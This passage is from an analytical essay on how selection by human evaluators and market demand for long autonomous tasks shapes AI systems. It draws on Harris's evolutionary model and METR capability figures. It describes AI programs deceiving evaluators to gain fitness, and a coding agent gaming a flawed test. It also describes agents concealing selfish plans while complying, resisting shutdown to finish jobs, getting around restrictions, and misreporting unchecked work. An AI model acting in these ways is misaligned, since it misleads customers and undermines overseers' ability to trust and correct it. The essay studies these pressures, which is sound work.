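Harris therefore adds a stronger condition. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then produces only identical copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges on the highest value that any line of designs can reach or approach.

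Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 makes a locked copy a tenth of the time and otherwise designs successors with a fitness of 1.5, whose descendants also stay at 1.5. Mean fitness first falls from 2 to 1.55. But the locked copies double every generation while the others grow by half, so the locked copies are a majority after eight more generations and about 97% of the population after 20. Locking preserves the best design so far while other programs keep searching for better ones. When lineages in Hintze's experiment switched off their own mutation, no others were left to keep searching.

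Fitness in this model is whatever people reward, which may not be what they want. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to the fitness a program gets from real capability, evolution will favour both capability and deception. Suppose fitness is the sum of a score for each. An honest program that scores 10 for capability then loses to a deceptive one that scores 8 for capability and 3 for deception, and both lose to a program that scores 10 and 3. If the first two start with equal numbers and keep those scores, the deceptive program's lineage is about 117 times as large as the honest one's after 50 generations.

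This is again self-interest in effect. Harris considers it unhelpful to attribute intentions to the programs, and "deception" in the model could be anything that makes evaluators overrate them. The result also depends on deception increasing fitness. If evaluators usually caught it and cut off the program's resources, selection in the same model would favour honesty.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance at well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of charming an evaluator, but a program can still pass a flawed test in ways its designers did not intend, as the coding agent did when it returned the wrong sales tax. High average fitness also does not guarantee safety if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and their ability to change strategy after watching people, so it cannot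 represent a program that studies its evaluators.

### What buyers pay for

For now, customers have much of the control that Harris attributes to people in general, and many want AI that can finish long jobs alone. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. According to its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), this length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The length doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows roughly tenfold a year.

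Agents that plan do better at long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent must get each step right 99.3% of the time to succeed half the time. An agent that predicts problems and checks its work has a large advantage, and no fixed set of responses could cover every problem that might come up. Hendrycks predicts that companies will copy the AI systems that reach their goals with the least human help, and METR's figures show that developers are building such systems.

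The customer supplies the goal, however, so a selfish motive adds nothing to the agent's value. An agent that spent 5% of its computing time on its own projects would be slower or more expensive than its rivals. But an agent that planned to pursue its own ends later, and did exactly what customers asked in the meantime, would sell as well as an honest one. Demand for long jobs therefore favours agents that plan, but it works against selfishness only when customers can see it.

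An ability to plan might bring some self-preservation with it. Almost any long job gives an agent a reason to stay switched on until the job is finished. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Boudry finds this argument weak, and distinguishes the lasting drives of animals from the narrow, temporary goals of programs. An agent that protected itself only until the job was done would have the kind of temporary goal Boudry describes. But customers pay for agents that recover from crashes and find ways around obstacles. If such agents also tend to get around restrictions, that tendency could spread as a correlated trait, even though no customer wants it.

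Long jobs are also harder to check. A customer who buys 27 hours of skilled work will rarely repeat it to see whether the agent did everything it reported. Software tests catch some false reports, but a market survey or legal review may have no equivalent test. In such work, customers pay partly for the appearance of success. In Harris's model, this situation favours deception, even among agents that want only to finish the job.
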